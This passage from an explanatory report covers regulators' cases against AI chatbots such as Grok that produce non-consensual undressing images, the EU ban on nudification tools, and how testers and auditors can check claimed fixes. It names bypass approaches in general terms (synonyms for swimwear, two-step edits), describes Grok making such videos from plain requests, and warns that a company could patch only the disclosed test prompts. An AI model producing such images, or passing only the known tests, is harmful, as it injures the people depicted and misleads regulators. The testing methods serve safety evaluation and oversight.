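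| Position at last report | Order in force since 26 March | Open on 14 October, no provisional decision | Open on 3 December |
| Possible penalty | €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each company | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

None of the three questions is about the share of requests that still fail. A company could satisfy Ofcom that it took proportionate steps and still have a chatbot that fails more often than its rivals' chatbots. It could also break the rule on risk reports while running a filter that works well. Readers should check which question a regulator answered before treating a closed case as proof of a fix.

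### What the EU ban adds

A European ban on "nudification" tools took effect on 2 December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* describes it as three additions to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the ban covers AI systems sold for making non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent this. Another part of the ban applies to those who use the systems.

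The rule on reasonable safety measures matters most for chatbots because nobody sells Grok or ChatGPT as an undressing tool, so a ban on tools made for that purpose would not cover them. Under the new rule, a developer may offer a general chatbot in the EU only if it has reasonable safeguards. The AI Act also applies to the company that supplies the AI system, so it can cover a standalone website or app that an investigation of X as a social network might not.

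The word "reasonable" is open to dispute. In March the European Parliament had wanted to exempt systems with *effective* measures that prevent users from making such images, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Effectiveness is judged mainly by results, so a company would struggle to defend any steady supply of prohibited pictures. Reasonableness also depends on what was possible and what it would have cost. That is fairer to a company whose filter fails once in 10,000 requests, but it also makes a poor filter easier to excuse.

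The evidence discussed in earlier sections would help to settle whether a company's safeguards are reasonable. If a chatbot undresses people in photos when plainly asked, and three rival products refuse the same request, its maker will struggle to defend its safeguards as reasonable. The maker has a good case if the chatbot fails only after 50 carefully altered attempts and the company repairs it within days. Regulators could make these judgments more predictable by publishing the tests they intend to use, though not the exact requests.

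Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The new ban fills a gap by applying to the AI system itself. But it will do little to help anyone judge a fix unless an authority tests the systems and publishes the results.

### Telling the company, or keeping the test secret

The companies in the Dutch case were right to complain that Offlimits told them on 9 March that Grok still failed but didn't say how. Engineers need to reproduce a failure to investigate it, and any competent tester should have been ready to provide the five items the companies listed. If Offlimits had given them its earlier tests at the meeting, they would have had three days to examine them before the hearing instead of one.

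The complaint is weaker when the tester made a plain request than when it used a bypass. A bypass may depend on exact wording that the company would never think of. But the judgment quotes the request Offlimits used for its video, and in it Offlimits openly asked for the undressing. The Guardian had reported the same kind of result in January. xAI didn't need Offlimits's wording to discover that Grok would turn a photograph of a clothed person into such a video, because its own staff could have asked for one.

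Offlimits also had good reason to be cautious, because a company that receives the exact prompts can block them and then show a judge that they no longer work. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but neither Offlimits nor the court could rule it out.

Holding back part of the set, as suggested earlier for variants, deals with both problems. Comparing the two parts also shows how narrow the fix is. Suppose a tester has 100 requests for the same kind of prohibited picture, and randomly chooses 50 to disclose. (The results are invented.)

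| | Failures before the fix | Failures after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 50 disclosed requests | 40 | 1 |
| 50 held-back requests | 40 | 30 |

The company could truthfully announce that it had reduced failures on the reported requests from 80% to 2%. But the safeguard still fails 60% of the time on the held-back requests, which the company never saw, so most of the improvement depends on having seen the requests. If both groups had fallen to about five failures, the fix would have worked about as well on the held-back requests as on the reported ones, which is what users need.

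Choosing at random which requests to disclose can spoil the comparison if the set contains near-copies. If ten versions of the same sentence are split evenly between the disclosed and held-back groups, a block on the disclosed five would probably catch the other five too, making a narrow fix look broad. It is better to sort the requests into families that share an approach, such as synonyms for swimwear or edits in two steps, and to disclose or hold back each family whole. Grouping reduces the effective sample size, so the tester needs many families.

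Secrecy is also harder to maintain with a chatbot than with a written exam, because every test request passes through the company's computers. The company may be able to find the held-back requests in its logs after the first run, especially if they all came from one account in one afternoon. Testers can spread them over several accounts and mix them with ordinary requests, but they should still treat a request as disclosed once they have sent it. For a before-and-after comparison, testers have to send some requests before the fix, so they should keep part of the set unused until afterwards. They can draw the unused requests at random from the same families as the earlier ones and compare the two failure rates.

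The company may suspect that a hostile tester searched for failures after the fix and presented them as a planned test. The tester can answer this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the held-back test file before the fix, so that anyone can later confirm that the file hasn't changed.

While a tester keeps the requests secret, other people may find the same gap. The tester should therefore tell the company immediately what kind of picture is getting through and on which surface, even without sharing every wording. The tester can set a date for disclosing the remaining wordings, such as two weeks after the announced fix, or sooner if the failure is dangerous.

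### An auditor with the old version

An independent auditor could hold the secret requests for both sides, so the company wouldn't see them before the test and the tester couldn't change them after seeing the results. The auditor could also have access to material that no company would give the public, including the scores and thresholds, the logs of refused requests, and a copy of the system from before the fix.

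The old copy would be especially valuable because outsiders never have one. It would have to include the filters and system prompt as well as the model, since most fixes change those. An auditor with both versions could send the same requests to each on the same afternoon and have people grade the pictures without knowing which version made them. If the failure rate fell from 60% to 5% and harmless requests worked as often as before, the company would have much better evidence than xAI offered in Amsterdam.

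An auditor that the company pays and can dismiss has a reason to choose easy requests, while one that also sells protection against bypasses, as Mindgard and Cisco do, has a reason to choose hard ones. A regulator or court could choose the auditor and charge the company, which would remove part of this conflict of interest. The contract should also let the auditor publish the failure rates, the number of trials and the list of surfaces tested without the company's approval. The company could ask for a delay in publishing details that would help people repeat a bypass, but it shouldn't be able to withhold a bad result.

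A neutral auditor would have helped in the Dutch case, where the two sides disagreed about whether Grok still made such videos. The auditor could have sent 100 requests to each of the four surfaces, using photographs of consenting adults, and reported the results within a few days. The prompts that mentioned a child's age would still have needed someone with legal permission to run them.
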